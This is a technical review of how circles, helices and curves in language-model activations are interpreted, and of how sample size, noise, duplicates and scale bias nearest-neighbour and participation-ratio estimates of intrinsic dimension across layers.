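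The experiment shows that this plane carries the information about which day the prompt names. It is weaker evidence that the circle itself matters, because any arrangement that keeps the seven days apart in a plane could carry the same information. Repeating the experiment with a circle fitted to the days in scrambled order would show how much the calendar order contributes.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. It does not rotate a point around the ring, although the ring makes it tempting to think that the model would add two days by rotating the point two places. Small transformers trained only on modular addition do something similar to this rotation.

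To locate the addition, they first used an optimisation procedure to search the residual stream for small subspaces that they could swap between prompts with predictable effects on the answer. At the last token, before the MLP of layer 18, they could change the starting month or the number of months with over 95% success. Just after that MLP, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and a subspace for the answer appeared. However, they could not reliably find the circle of answers at this position until layers 22 to 25.

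Copying the subspace for the sum from a month question into a plain addition prompt made the model give the expected number, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The model never answered with a month. Different sums that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15 for March, gave different numbers, which would be impossible if the model had already wrapped them around a circle of twelve months. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, the copied subspace produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

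These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the input to the calculation, not the calculation itself. Moving the point on the circle changes which day the model starts from, but the later layers can read that day as a number and add to it without using the circle.

### Seven places or a continuous circle

Drawing a curve through the seven points for the days of the week assumes that the positions between them mean something. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where the phrase "very early on" moved a day's point slightly towards the day before, and "very late on" moved it towards the day after. They concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time.

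Gupta and colleagues confirmed the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them to be small. Clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, about an eighth of the distance to the next day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation with clock time (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

They then tested which direction the model uses. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation for the day up to halfway towards the next or previous day, which changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the direction outside the ring that separates late from early lowered the predicted hour by 1.8 hours when they moved towards early and raised it by 1.1 hours when they moved towards late.

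Steering around the ring at layer 2 gave a similar result. The output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays. Wurgaft and colleagues had reported smooth changes in another 2026 paper, but they steered at layer 28, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes at that layer, possibly because few layers remained to turn a mixture of two days into one or the other.

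As prompts became less certain between two days, the activations mostly moved inwards along the line between one of the days and the centre, rather than around the ring to the other day, so uncertainty didn't fill the gaps either. In web text, the activations for each weekday scattered widely, but most of the scatter came from context shifting all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, the typical distance from a weekday's average fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven separate clusters.

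The model may well represent the days as seven discrete points that happen to lie in a circle. Gupta and colleagues do not call the circle itself spurious, and they note that the weekday names contribute to the staircase because they are separate words. Colours or temperatures, which vary continuously, could give a different result.

### Numbers and character counts

Because numbers have an order, one would expect their representations to form a horseshoe. Engels and colleagues cite an example from Hanna and colleagues, who found a U-shaped representation of the numbers from 0 to 100 in GPT-2 but also found that it was not causal.

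In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported a different shape, a helix of numbers, and proposed that models use it to add. Feucht and colleagues tested for the helix's circular components in Llama 3.1 8B by training linear probes to recover sines and cosines of the sum with every period from 1 to 150. The probes reliably recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

Smoothness can't explain this list, because smooth data have the least variance in fast waves such as period 2, which alternates between even and odd numbers. The other 144 periods are also a useful comparison, because probes flexible enough to draw a circle of any period in the data would have found periods of 7 and 13 as easily as 10.

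Similarity in the training text is harder to rule out as an explanation. People write numbers in base 10, so numbers with the same last digit may appear in similar contexts, which could create circles that the model doesn't use. The stronger evidence therefore comes from removing neurons. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons, that write into the subspace for the sum. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%.

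The 28 neurons fall into groups, and each group's activity repeats with one of the periods and writes into the circle of the same period. Two of them track whether the sum is even or odd, and removing just those two shifted the model's answers towards neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

Probes trained only on addition also steered answers about months, weekdays and hours. But Feucht and colleagues had to make the inserted circles ten times as large as the natural ones, which suggests that other parts of the activation also encode the sum. They examined only one model closely and note that the mechanism may differ in others.

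In 2025 Gurnee and colleagues described a curve in a language model's activations that represents the number of characters in a line of text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a curve that a model uses to break lines at the right width, and as an example of "ripples", extra bends that appear when more than two components are examined. Any count would produce both the curve and the ripples if activations became steadily less similar as the counts got further apart, because later principal components oscillate faster as the count increases. The evidence that this curve is meaningful therefore comes mostly from how the model uses it rather than from its shape.

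### Circles from the statistics of text

Why should months form a circle in a model that doesn't calculate with it? Karkada and colleagues derive the shape from how often words appear near each other. They start with word embedding models, such as word2vec, which learn a vector for each word from these co-occurrences alone. The dimensions of the vectors correspond to the leading eigenvectors of a matrix whose entry for two words is approximately

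log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated.

How often two months appear together in text, relative to how common each word is, depends almost entirely on how many months apart they are. January appears with February about as often as June does with July, for example. The matrix of these values is therefore shift-invariant, as it is for smooth noise, so its eigenvectors are waves. Plotting the months along these eigenvectors gives a circle, because the months wrap around at the end of the year. Plotting years gives an open curve.

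Karkada and colleagues found that the similarity of months and years falls roughly exponentially with distance. On a ring of circumference 2, the variance of each component in the nth sine–cosine pair is then proportional to

1 / (1 + π²σ²n²)

where σ is the distance over which similarity falls by a factor of e. If σ is half the ring, each of the first two components holds about 29% of the variance and each of the next two about 8%. A random walk that returns to its start gives almost the same shares. The theory also predicts the Lissajous curves that appear when one plots other pairs of components, and Karkada and colleagues found them in embeddings of years trained on Wikipedia.

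The same theory explains why simple probes work so well. Gurnee and Tegmark found that a linear probe could recover dates and places from a language model's activations, even from only a few principal components. A few slow waves can add up to an approximately straight line, so a linear probe would also work on any other smooth, ordered set of words. For one-dimensional quantities, the bound on the probe's error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components.

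Karkada and colleagues tested whether models arrange the months in a circle by copying lists of months in order. They deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia matrix, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a verb.) Other words provide information about the season. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August. A few such words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

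Other papers report similar results. Karkada and colleagues cite Prieto and colleagues, who in 2026 found cyclic correlations between months in Wikipedia and showed that small autoencoders learn circles from these correlations by doing approximately what PCA does. More generally, a 2025 paper by Modell and colleagues relates distances between activations to distances between the concepts they represent.

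But large models do more than store these statistics. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder as the activations pass through the layers. A fixed vector for each word could not change with the context.

Feucht and colleagues describe such shapes, in passing, as "an artifact of data statistics". Whether these explanations make the circles artifacts depends on what the circles are used to show. A circle is good evidence that the model has learned which months are close to each other, because months with unrelated activations would almost never form one. It is very weak evidence that the model calculates with a circle, because word embeddings, which calculate nothing, give the same circle, and so does GPT-2, which fails the task.

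| Finding | Possible artifact | Evidence against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled layer paths in GPT-2 (Sarfati and colleagues) | Running sum with a shared part | Random weights give straight paths | Training creates the path, but its shape does not reveal stages |
| Curved layer paths in Llama 3.1 8B (Fernando and Guitchounts) | Random walk with drift | Paths return after displacement in the middle layers | The walk could explain the curve, but not so easily the return |
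| 10.74 rotations per coordinate (Fernando and Guitchounts) | A random walk makes about 11 | A shuffle that may have separated values from their slopes | Probably an artifact |
| Position helix (Yedidia) and spiral (Song and Zhong) | Smoothness gives about one and a quarter turns | Many turns of fixed length would be evidence | Open |
| Weekday and month circles (Engels and colleagues) | Similarity in the training text | Moving the point changes the answer | Real order that identifies the day or month; no sign that Llama 3.1 8B adds by rotation |
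| Continuous weekday ring (Engels and colleagues) | A line drawn through seven points | Small shifts with time of day, matched by phrases unrelated to time | Seven separate places fit better |
| U-shape of numbers (Hanna and colleagues) | Horseshoe from order | None; the shape was not causal | Order only |
| Number circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 (Feucht and colleagues) | Smooth order, or similarity between numerals | Fast periods; removing 28 neurons cuts accuracy from 95% to 24% | Real and used in Llama 3.1 8B |
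| Character-count curve (Gurnee and colleagues) | Arch and ripples from order | Reported use in placing line breaks | Expected shape; its importance depends on the use |

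## How dimension estimates depend on sample size, noise and scale

Researchers usually estimate a layer's dimension by running thousands of separate texts through the model and keeping one activation from each. These activations have no order that PCA could turn into waves, but the estimates can still mislead because they depend on the number of texts, on small variations in the activations and on the distances between activations.

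### The participation ratio of a small sample

The participation ratio, which measures linear dimension from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, is too low when estimated from few samples. To see by how much, suppose that each of P activation vectors contains N independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance is the same in every direction, so the true participation ratio is N.

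The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, and their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all its entries. Each of the P diagonal entries is the squared length of one activation, which is about N. The remaining entries, nearly P² of them, are inner products of independent activations, and their squares average N. Therefore

PR ≈ (NP)² / (N²P + NP²) = NP / (N + P)

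With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 samples, this formula gives an estimate of 804. With 10,000 samples, the estimate is still only 2,906. The estimates are too low because of the term N²P, in which each activation is multiplied by itself. With 1,000 samples, that term makes up 80% of the denominator.

The same argument works for data that spread over fewer dimensions. If the true participation ratio is D, then

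1/PR ≈ 1/P + 1/D

Chun and colleagues derive this relation with a third term, 1/Q, to account for recording only Q cells from a large population. They assume that the activations have similar lengths. If a few are much longer than the rest, those few dominate the sums, and the effective number of samples is smaller than P.

Their correction leaves out every product of a sample with itself. For data whose true mean is zero, the corrected ratio is

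average of |xᵢ|²|xⱼ|² / average of (xᵢ · xⱼ)²

where both averages run over pairs of different samples. In the example above, the numerator is N² and the denominator is N, so the result is N however many samples there are. Subtracting an estimated mean makes every sample depend on all the others, so the full formula uses groups of up to four different samples. The numerator and the denominator are each correct on average, but dividing one by the other leaves a small bias.

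Chun and colleagues first tested the correction on artificial data with 50 true dimensions. For 200 inputs and 100 neurons, their formula gives an uncorrected ratio of about 29. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

One language model test used 483 sentences in each of nine languages and recorded the last token's activation, a vector of 4,096 numbers, at each layer of a Llama 3 model. Using fewer sentences lowered the uncorrected dimension estimate but barely changed the corrected one. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the uncorrected estimate was much too low, but its overall rise and fall across the layers was still visible.

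The formula explains both results. With 48 samples, true values of 20, 100 and 1,000 would give estimates of 14, 32 and 46. The estimates are in the same order as the true values, but the high ones are much closer together.

The test shows that the corrected estimate is stable, but it can't show whether the estimate is right, because nobody knows the true dimension of these activations. The correction also assumes independent samples, and a thousand tokens from ten texts are not independent. It doesn't remove the random-walk artifact either, because different points on a walk really do have similar positions. The corrected participation ratio of a long walk would still be about 2.5.

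### Estimating dimension from neighbours

Nearest-neighbour estimators use the relation between distance and volume. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the length covered on a line, quadruples the area covered on a surface, and multiplies the volume covered in d dimensions by 2ᵈ. If points lie at random with constant density, the average number within a distance r of a given point is therefore proportional to rᵈ.

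Levina and Bickel turned this law into an estimator in 2004. Let T₁ to Tₖ be the distances from one point to its k nearest neighbours. Once Tₖ is fixed, the other k − 1 neighbours lie at random inside a ball of that radius, so each has probability (r/Tₖ)ᵈ of being closer than r. The probability density of its distance is the derivative of this, d rᵈ⁻¹/Tₖᵈ. Multiplying the densities of the k − 1 neighbours and taking the logarithm gives

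(k − 1) log d − d Σ log(Tₖ/Tᵢ) + terms that do not contain d

This is the log-likelihood of d. It is largest at

d = (k − 1) / Σ log(Tₖ/Tᵢ)

which is the formula that Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, use. Every point in the data gives one such estimate. As Doimo (2025) explains in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, MacKay later showed that one should average the inverses of these estimates and then invert the result. Averaging the estimates themselves makes the answer too high by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2), or 12.5% for ten neighbours.

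TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only the two nearest neighbours. If μ is the second distance divided by the first, the probability that μ exceeds some value x is x⁻ᵈ, and the likelihood estimate from n points is

d = n / Σ log μ

The formula does not include the density of the points, which only has to be constant as far as each point's second neighbour rather than throughout the data. The random error is also small, about 3% for 1,000 points. Most of the errors that matter are systematic, so a narrow error bar is little evidence that the estimate is right.

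Gride, published in 2022, generalises TwoNN by taking μ to be the distance to neighbour 2k divided by the distance to neighbour k. Doimo derives its distribution from the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours:

p(μ) = d (μᵈ − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ / (B(k, k) μ⁽²ᵏ⁻¹⁾ᵈ⁺¹)

where B(k, k) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is a simpler way to see what it means. The smaller ball occupies a fraction μ⁻ᵈ of the larger ball's volume, and this fraction behaves like the middle value of 2k − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1. Its median is therefore ½, and the median of μ is 2¹ᐟᵈ for every k. A larger k reduces the scatter around that median and makes the estimator look over a greater distance. For k = 1, Gride is the same as TwoNN.

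### Why high dimensions are hard to tell apart

The median ratio 2¹ᐟᵈ approaches 1 quickly as the dimension rises:

| Dimension | Median ratio of second to first distance | Reduction in neighbour distance from ten times the points | Factor of extra points that halves the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.414 | 68% | 4 |
| 5 | 1.149 | 37% | 32 |
| 20 | 1.035 | 11% | about a million |
| 200 | 1.0035 | 1.1% | about 10⁶⁰ |

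Distinguishing 20 dimensions from 200 requires detecting a change of about 3% in a ratio of distances, so any effect that shifts the ratio by that much can change the estimate tenfold.

The last two columns follow from the same volume law. With n points in d dimensions, the distance to the nearest neighbour is proportional to n⁻¹ᐟᵈ, so more data brings neighbours much closer on a surface but hardly any closer in 20 dimensions. In 20 dimensions, collecting ten times as many texts therefore reduces the random error but barely changes the scale at which the dimension is estimated.

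The distance between nearest neighbours is often too large to count as local. Suppose 10,000 points lie at random in a 20-dimensional cube. From the volume of a 20-dimensional ball, we would expect a point's nearest neighbour to be about three quarters of the cube's side away. Because the cube has 40 faces, about 99% of the points also lie within a tenth of the side from at least one face. A ball centred on a point and reaching its nearest neighbour therefore extends outside the cube. As the ball's radius r grows, a larger fraction of it lies outside, where there are no points, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than r²⁰ and the dimension estimate is too low.

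TwoNN also underestimates the dimension of a cloud without sharp edges, because the cloud's density falls towards the outside. If 1,000 points are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with equal variance in 200 directions, a point's nearest neighbour is typically 87% as far away as a randomly chosen point. TwoNN should then return about 70 instead of 200, and about 80 with 10,000 points. The error is much smaller in 20 dimensions, where 1,000 points should give an estimate of 16 or 17.

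The error is hard to notice because the estimate grows so slowly. Doubling the sample from 1,000 to 2,000 points raises the estimate from about 70 to about 73, which looks like convergence. In Schulte and Rügamer's tests on artificial data, TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator also underestimated the dimension, and by more as the true dimension rose. They note that people often treat such estimates as lower bounds. That is reasonable for clean data, but noise can push an estimate above the true value.

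Some estimators try to correct the shortfall. DANCo, which Doimo describes, compares the distances and angles between neighbours with those in artificial data of known dimension and the same number of points. Its correction depends on how closely the real data resemble a uniform ball. GeoMLE repeats the Levina–Bickel estimate on random subsets, plots the results against neighbour distance and extrapolates the curve to zero distance. The extrapolation needs a wide enough range of distances, which high-dimensional data rarely have.

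**The Eckmann–Ruelle limit.** In 1992 Eckmann and Ruelle worked out how large a dimension a given number of points can reveal. They derived their limit for the correlation dimension, an older estimate by Grassberger and Procaccia. It counts the pairs of points closer than r and takes the dimension from the slope of log count against log r. With n points there are about n²/2 pairs. If the greatest distance is R, about (n²/2)(r/R)ᵈ pairs are closer than r, and at least one must remain for the slope to extend that far down. Leaving out the factor of ½, this requires

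d < 2 log n / log(R/r)

If the slope must cover a tenfold range of distances, the limit for n points is 2 log₁₀ n, which is 6 for 1,000 points, 8 for 10,000 and 12 for a million.

The limit doesn't apply directly to TwoNN, which uses one ratio per point and doesn't need distances that span a tenfold range. On ideal data with constant density and no edges, TwoNN would correctly estimate a dimension of 200 from 1,000 points. But the limit shows how narrow the range of distances is in high-dimensional data. By the same formula, the two closest of 1,000 points in 20 dimensions are still half as far apart as the two farthest. TwoNN's estimate then relies on the density being constant over half the width of the data.

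### Noise, curvature, duplicates and dependence

Random noise usually spreads over all N coordinates. If its standard deviation in each coordinate is σ, it adds about 2Nσ² to the squared distance between any two points. When N is large, this amount hardly varies from pair to pair, so it moves the ratio of a point's second-nearest-neighbour distance to its nearest-neighbour distance closer to 1, which raises the estimate. The estimate roughly doubles when the added amount equals the squared distance between neighbours. With 4,096 coordinates, this happens when σ is only 1.1% of the distance between neighbours.

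Brain recordings are noisy, so Chun and colleagues record the responses twice and multiply values from one recording by values from the other, which cancels independent noise on average. They also estimate intrinsic dimension by applying their corrected ratio inside small balls of data. In a simulation with noise, this recovered the true dimension, while TwoNN greatly overestimated it.

A deterministic network gives the same activation each time it runs on the same text, so its activations have no measurement noise apart from rounding. But a text also changes an activation in many small ways unrelated to the structure a researcher is looking for, and these changes affect a dimension estimate as noise would. Repeating the run doesn't average them out, because they are the same each time.

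Curvature distorts the dimension estimate only when the neighbourhoods are large compared with the bends. On a circle, neighbourhoods as wide as the radius raise the estimate from 1 to about 1.1. The error is larger on a tightly wound coil, because a neighbourhood can include points from the next turn.

Gradual changes in density from one region to another have little effect on TwoNN, but changes within a neighbourhood bias its estimate. For example, if the density around a point falls with distance r as r⁻ᵃ, the number of neighbours within r grows as rᵈ⁻ᵃ, and TwoNN gives d − a instead of the true dimension d. The estimate is too high around a gap in the data, where density increases with distance.

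*Near-duplicates* can distort the estimate much more. Web text contains many passages that differ by only a few characters and so give almost identical activations. If the true dimension is 20, log μ averages 0.05. If 1% of the points have a near-duplicate a thousand times closer than their next neighbour, log μ is 6.9 for those points, which raises the average to 0.12 and lowers the TwoNN estimate to about 8. Exact duplicates make the distance to the nearest neighbour zero and the ratio μ infinite. One can delete duplicates or discard the largest ratios, but groups of three or more near-copies are harder to spot because both distances are tiny and their ratio can look ordinary.

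All the formulas assume independent points, but successive points on a trajectory depend on each other. In a high-dimensional random walk, the two nearest neighbours of a position are the positions one step before and one step after it. They are almost equally far away, so TwoNN gives a very large dimension estimate. At larger scales, Gride settles near 2, whether the walk has a hundred dimensions or a million, because distance grows as the square root of the number of steps and the number of neighbours within r therefore grows as r². Someone who applied Gride to saved weights from a training run could wrongly conclude that the weights move along a two-dimensional surface.

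### A circle with 18.7 dimensions

In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) planned to measure the dimension of activations in small networks and first checked the estimators on spheres of known dimension. The test data had 500 points in 32 coordinates, with noise of size 0.05. TwoNN estimated the dimension of a circle as 18.7 instead of 1. For spheres of dimension 1 to 8, its estimates were roughly 2 to 18 times the true value.

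Adly attributes the failure to neighbour distances that lose contrast when there are few points, when the surface curves within a neighbourhood, and when the space has many more dimensions than the surface. None of these conditions would produce the error without the noise. With 500 random points, the random error would be only about 4%. On a circle of radius 1, the average gap between those points is 0.013, and the circle is practically straight over that distance. The distances between points on the circle are the same in 32 coordinates as in two.

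If 0.05 is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, noise alone puts two points √(2 × 32) × 0.05 = 0.4 apart, about 32 times the average gap between neighbouring points on the circle. A point's nearest neighbours are then whichever of the many points on a nearby stretch of the circle have similar noise. TwoNN therefore measures almost entirely the dimension of the noise, which is 32, and underestimates it because there are so few points. A calculation with these numbers gives about 18, very close to Adly's result.

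It is unclear from Adly's description whether 0.05 applies to each coordinate or to the whole displacement. If it applies to the whole displacement, noise still puts two points 0.07 apart, more than five times the gap, but the predicted estimate is lower, at about 13. The measured estimate of 18.7 fits the per-coordinate reading better.

Collecting more points would make this estimate worse, because the gaps between points would shrink while the noise stayed the same. The estimate would climb slowly towards 32. Measuring at a larger scale would help only partly. At a distance of 1, the noise and the curvature together still raise the estimate to about 1.3, and no other scale does much better, because the circle is only five times as wide as the noise distance.

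Because of the calibration, Adly drew no conclusions from his measurements of the networks. He had decided beforehand to reject the estimators if their average error exceeded 50%. The artificial spheres in his test had the same numbers of points and coordinates as the activations he wanted to study, but the test cannot show whether the activations contain comparable noise.

### Points spaced too evenly

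TwoNN can also fail without noise. Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1. As they added points, the TwoNN estimate grew without limit. The Levina–Bickel estimator didn't give the correct value of 1 either.

Every point on the helix except the two at the ends has one neighbour on each side at exactly the same distance, so μ = 1 and log μ = 0. At each end, the second neighbour is about twice as far away as the first, so log μ is about 0.69. The sum of log μ over the whole helix is therefore about 1.39 however many points there are, and the likelihood version of TwoNN returns n/1.39, or about 144 for 200 points.

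The Levina–Bickel estimator does better because it uses more neighbours. On an evenly spaced line, the distances from a point to its neighbours are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on, in units of the gap between points. The estimate is 1.38 with ten neighbours and 1.20 with twenty. Adding points doesn't change these values, since the ratios between the distances stay the same.

Both estimators assume that points fall at random, so that some neighbours are close by chance and others far. Even spacing removes that variation, which raises the estimated dimension. Random points on the same helix would give an estimate close to 1.

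The problem in the helix example could also arise in trained networks, because some training methods push the representations of different inputs apart. Mordacq and colleagues point out that the training objectives of self-supervised image models, which learn without labels, make the data points depend on one another. If training spreads points more evenly than chance would, nearest-neighbour estimates rise even when the dimension of the underlying surface is unchanged.

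Another estimator uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight links that connects all the points. The tree's total length grows as n⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ᐟᵈ, where n is the number of points and d is the dimension. For points spaced evenly along a helix, the tree follows the curve, so its length barely grows as points are added and the estimate is correctly 1.

In high dimensions, this method is as sensitive as the others. The exponent is 0.95 in 20 dimensions and 0.995 in 200, where an error of 0.0025 would change the estimate from 200 to 133 or 400, depending on its sign. Across 33 image models, Mordacq and colleagues found that a simple classifier trained on the representations tended to be more accurate when the estimate was lower, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. The estimate can still be useful for predicting accuracy even if it is wrong about the number of dimensions.

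### Reading an estimate against scale

Because a dimension estimate depends on the scale, many researchers plot estimates at a series of scales. To reach larger scales, they commonly either apply TwoNN to smaller and smaller random subsets, in which neighbours are farther apart, or keep all the points and use Gride with farther neighbours. They then look for a plateau, a range of scales over which the estimate stays constant.

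Doimo compared TwoNN and Gride on a flat spiral of 20,000 points, with noise of standard deviation σ in both coordinates. When neighbours were closer than σ, the estimate was 2, because the noise fills the plane. When they were more than 10σ apart, it was 1, the dimension of the spiral. In between, TwoNN on subsets of the points still favoured two dimensions over one when the average neighbour distance was around 4σ, whereas Gride already favoured one at about 3σ. Gride uses farther neighbours, whose distances vary less from point to point, so fewer of them fall within the range of the noise.

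Both plateaus on the spiral are correct, because the data fill a two-dimensional band at small scales and follow a curve at large ones. Choosing one plateau as the intrinsic dimension means deciding which variation is noise. That is easy for the spiral, because Doimo added the noise himself. In a language model, the small variations may carry information that the model uses, and we can't determine from the plot alone whether to ignore them.

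A plateau means much more if it covers a wide range of distances. Many plots don't show this range, because their horizontal axis is the number of points or the rank of the neighbour. Keeping only one point in 512 on the spiral makes the gaps along the curve 512 times as long, but in 20 dimensions the same reduction increases neighbour distances by only 37%. Schulte and Rügamer used six versions of Gride on language models, from the first and second neighbours up to the 32nd and 64th. If the activations had 20 dimensions, the 64th neighbour would be only about 23% farther away than the first, so six similar estimates would all come from nearly the same scale.

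A plateau should start at a scale well above the noise and end at one that is small compared with the bends and the width of the data. No range of scales in the circle test meets both conditions. The estimated dimension would fall from about 18 to a broad minimum near 1.3, which is easy to mistake for a plateau.

Even a long plateau is meaningful only if the points are independent, since the random walk also produces a plateau, near 2. One check is to see where each point's nearest neighbours come from. If most come from the same document as the point, or from adjacent steps of the same run, the plateau reflects how the data were collected.

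In the strict mathematical definition, dimension is a limit as distance goes to zero. Schulte and Rügamer point out that a language model has a finite vocabulary, so its token embeddings are a finite set of points, which has dimension zero under this definition. The hidden activations of all finite texts also have dimension zero, because there are only countably many such texts. A positive estimate for a language model therefore always describes its activations at some finite scale. Comparing two layers requires checking that the scales are comparable relative to the spread of each layer's activations.

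## The rise and fall of estimated dimension across layers

Estimates of the dimension of a network's activations usually rise in the early layers and fall in the later ones. Ansuini and colleagues reported this pattern in 2019 in convolutional networks that classify images. In the last hidden layer, their TwoNN estimates ranged from 13 to 24, and networks with lower estimates there tended to be more accurate.

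### Proteins, images and text

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar hump in two families of transformers. ESM-2 reads a protein as a sequence of amino acids and learns to fill in missing ones. Image GPT reads a picture as a sequence of coloured pixels and learns to predict the next one. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over all positions in the sequence, so each protein or picture became a single point.

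Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five language models: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. All have 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. They drew 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three text collections, split them into sets of 10,000, and used the last token's activation at each layer. They picked a scale by eye from a range where the Gride estimate levelled off, most often the scale that compares the distances to a point's 32nd and 64th nearest neighbours.

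| Models | Points | Estimator | Estimate at the peak | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters | 25,299 proteins | TwoNN | about 20, 25 and 32 | 5 to 7, then a rise near the output |
| Image GPT with 76 million, 455 million and 1.4 billion parameters | 90,000 pictures | TwoNN | about 25, 28 and 32 | about 22, then a lower second peak in the two larger models |
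| Five language models with about 7 billion parameters | 10,000 passages per estimate | Gride | of order 10 | lower, then a second peak near the output |

In four of the language models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly ended by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. The second peak was usually smaller than the first, but in OLMo it was just as high. In all three families, larger models had higher peaks.

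### The peak as a phase of abstraction

Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the phase in which a language model first completes an abstract analysis of its input, covering grammar and meaning rather than wording. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia it grew during training. When the researchers shuffled the words in each collection, the estimates stayed low in every layer. Shuffling doesn't change how common each word is, so the last tokens were about as varied as in ordinary text, and the peak must depend partly on how the words fit together.

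They also trained small classifiers on each layer's activations. The classifiers became worse at recovering a sentence's length or the presence of particular words, starting shortly before or during the peak. They became better at detecting two swapped words, an implausible order of events or a word that made no sense in context, and their accuracy on these tasks reached or came close to its highest level within the peak. Classifiers for toxic comments and for the sentiment of film reviews followed the same pattern.

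OPT is the most informative case because both the peak and the rise in the classifiers' accuracy on grammar and meaning came late. The other four models peak in roughly the same place, and many things change in the first third of a network, so matching timing there is weaker evidence of a link. Accuracy also stayed high after the estimates had fallen, so the classifiers give evidence about where the peak starts but not about why it ends.

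A third kind of evidence comes from nearest neighbours, and it would stand even if the dimension estimates meant nothing. Cheng and colleagues took each passage's nearest neighbour in one layer and checked how close it ranked in another. A passage's nearest neighbour in layers around the peak was not close to it in the first layer. But the same passages tended to be neighbours in the peak layers of different models.

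Valeriani and colleagues place the abstract content after the peak, where the estimates are low. In ESM-2, they counted how many of a protein's ten nearest neighbours were distant evolutionary relatives. The share rose to about 0.8 during the peak, stayed there while the estimates were low, and dropped to 0.4 in the last layer. In the largest Image GPT, the share of neighbours with the same label reached its maximum of 0.35 about 40% of the way through the network, where the estimate was at its minimum. A preliminary analysis of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters gave the same result for the sentiment of sentences.

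The two groups used different tests, which could explain the disagreement. A trained classifier can detect a distinction that accounts for very little of the variance, whereas a count of neighbours detects it only once it dominates the distances. A model could therefore compute a sentence's sentiment during the peak and only afterwards lose the other variation that keeps sentences of the same sentiment apart.

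Doimo describes a similar grouping late in ResNet152, an image classifier. At layer 34 the activations formed a single cloud. By layer 97 they had split into animals and objects, and around layer 140 they split into the individual classes.

The link between the peak and the quality of a language model is weaker than it looks. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, an earlier peak went with better prediction of the next token (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01). A higher peak also went with better prediction, but the evidence for that was weaker (p = 0.09). The p-values were calculated as if the 15 combinations were independent, but they come from only five models, and each model's peak begins in nearly the same layer for all three collections. With five independent points, a rank correlation of 0.7 or stronger, positive or negative, arises by chance almost one time in four.

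*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) reports that a layer's estimated dimension corresponds closely to how well its activations predict people's brain responses to language. Both quantities change gradually from layer to layer, which makes a strong correlation between them more likely to arise by chance. Two independent random walks often have a correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5.

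### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer argue that none of these profiles can show the true dimension of the activations. A map is Lipschitz if, for some constant L, it never makes the distance between two points more than L times as large. Linear layers, convolutions and the usual activation functions are Lipschitz, and so is any chain of Lipschitz maps. Self-attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, but not when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

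Their argument uses the pointwise dimension, which TwoNN, Gride and the Levina–Bickel estimator all aim to estimate. Let μ(r) be the probability that a random data point falls within a distance r of a given point. The pointwise dimension is the limit of

log μ(r) / log r

as r shrinks to zero. On a surface, μ(r) is proportional to r², so the limit is 2.

Now apply a Lipschitz map. Every point within r of the original point lands within Lr of its image. If ν is the corresponding probability after the map, then ν(Lr) is at least μ(r). Taking logarithms and dividing by log(Lr), which is negative for small r, turns the inequality round:

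log ν(Lr) / log(Lr) ≤ log μ(r) / (log r + log L)

As r approaches zero, log r tends to minus infinity and log L becomes negligible in comparison. The map therefore cannot increase the dimension, and neither can any later layer.

The estimates do rise, so Schulte and Rügamer conclude that they don't track the true dimension even in relative terms. The theorem still applies if the data lie on several separate surfaces, one for each class of image, because it holds for each surface separately. Schulte and Rügamer's estimates for single ImageNet classes in ResNet-34 also rose.

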